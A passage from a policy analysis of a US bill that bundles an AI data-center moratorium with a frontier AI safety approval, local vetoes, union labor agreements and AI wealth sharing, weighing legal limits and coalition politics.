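Only the first row clearly belongs in a safety approval. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI, an advocacy group that wants strong federal rules, says such an approval would need testing before release, independent review of the developer's work, and a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for the government to block the most dangerous models. ARI would have federal law override state laws only for that narrow task and leave states free to legislate on most other subjects.

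It is harder to decide where privacy and civil rights belong. A general-purpose model can write poems for one customer and screen job applicants for another, so a review before release can't catch every discriminatory use. A separate license for sensitive uses, like the one Malgieri and Pasquale propose, might work better than fines after the harm. The bill's phrase about the "well-being of working families" should be left out of the safety approval, because officials could use it to bring back the goals in most of the other rows.

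The local veto would also need limits. If a town could reject a data center for any reason, it could demand a sports stadium in return for its consent, as towns once demanded services from cable companies. Restricting the grounds for rejection to a closed list of noise, water, traffic and similar harms would prevent that. Many of the bill's supporters would object, since they want residents to be able to refuse a data center simply because they don't want it.

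States and cities have limited power to require union jobs as a condition of a building permit. In 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Los Angeles could not make a taxi company's franchise depend on settling a strike, because federal labor law leaves such disputes to the employer and the union. The bill asks for project labor agreements, which are contracts with unions that cover a whole building project. Congress could require these agreements through a federal labor statute, without involving the permit office.

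Supporters would lose a good deal if the two were separated, above all the threat of a halt. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Washington Examiner that data centers supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023 (*Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). The group opposes the bill, but if its figures are roughly right, a halt would give many powerful companies a reason to press Congress for a law on sharing AI wealth, and a stand-alone tax bill would not.

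Congress could also pass the popular parts and leave out the rest. It has already acted on data centers' electricity costs but has done nothing comparable about job losses or the public's share of AI profits. Once electricity bills stop rising, people who joined the campaign because of their bills have less reason to care whether anyone tests AI models.

Putting everything in the table into one bill would keep the allies together for a single vote, but the extra parts can lose votes. Sanders was among 25 senators who voted against advancing the November energy bill, according to *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026). Another was Jeff Merkley of Oregon, who wanted data centers to pay their fair share but thought the rest of the bill would encourage fossil fuels and weaken environmental protections.
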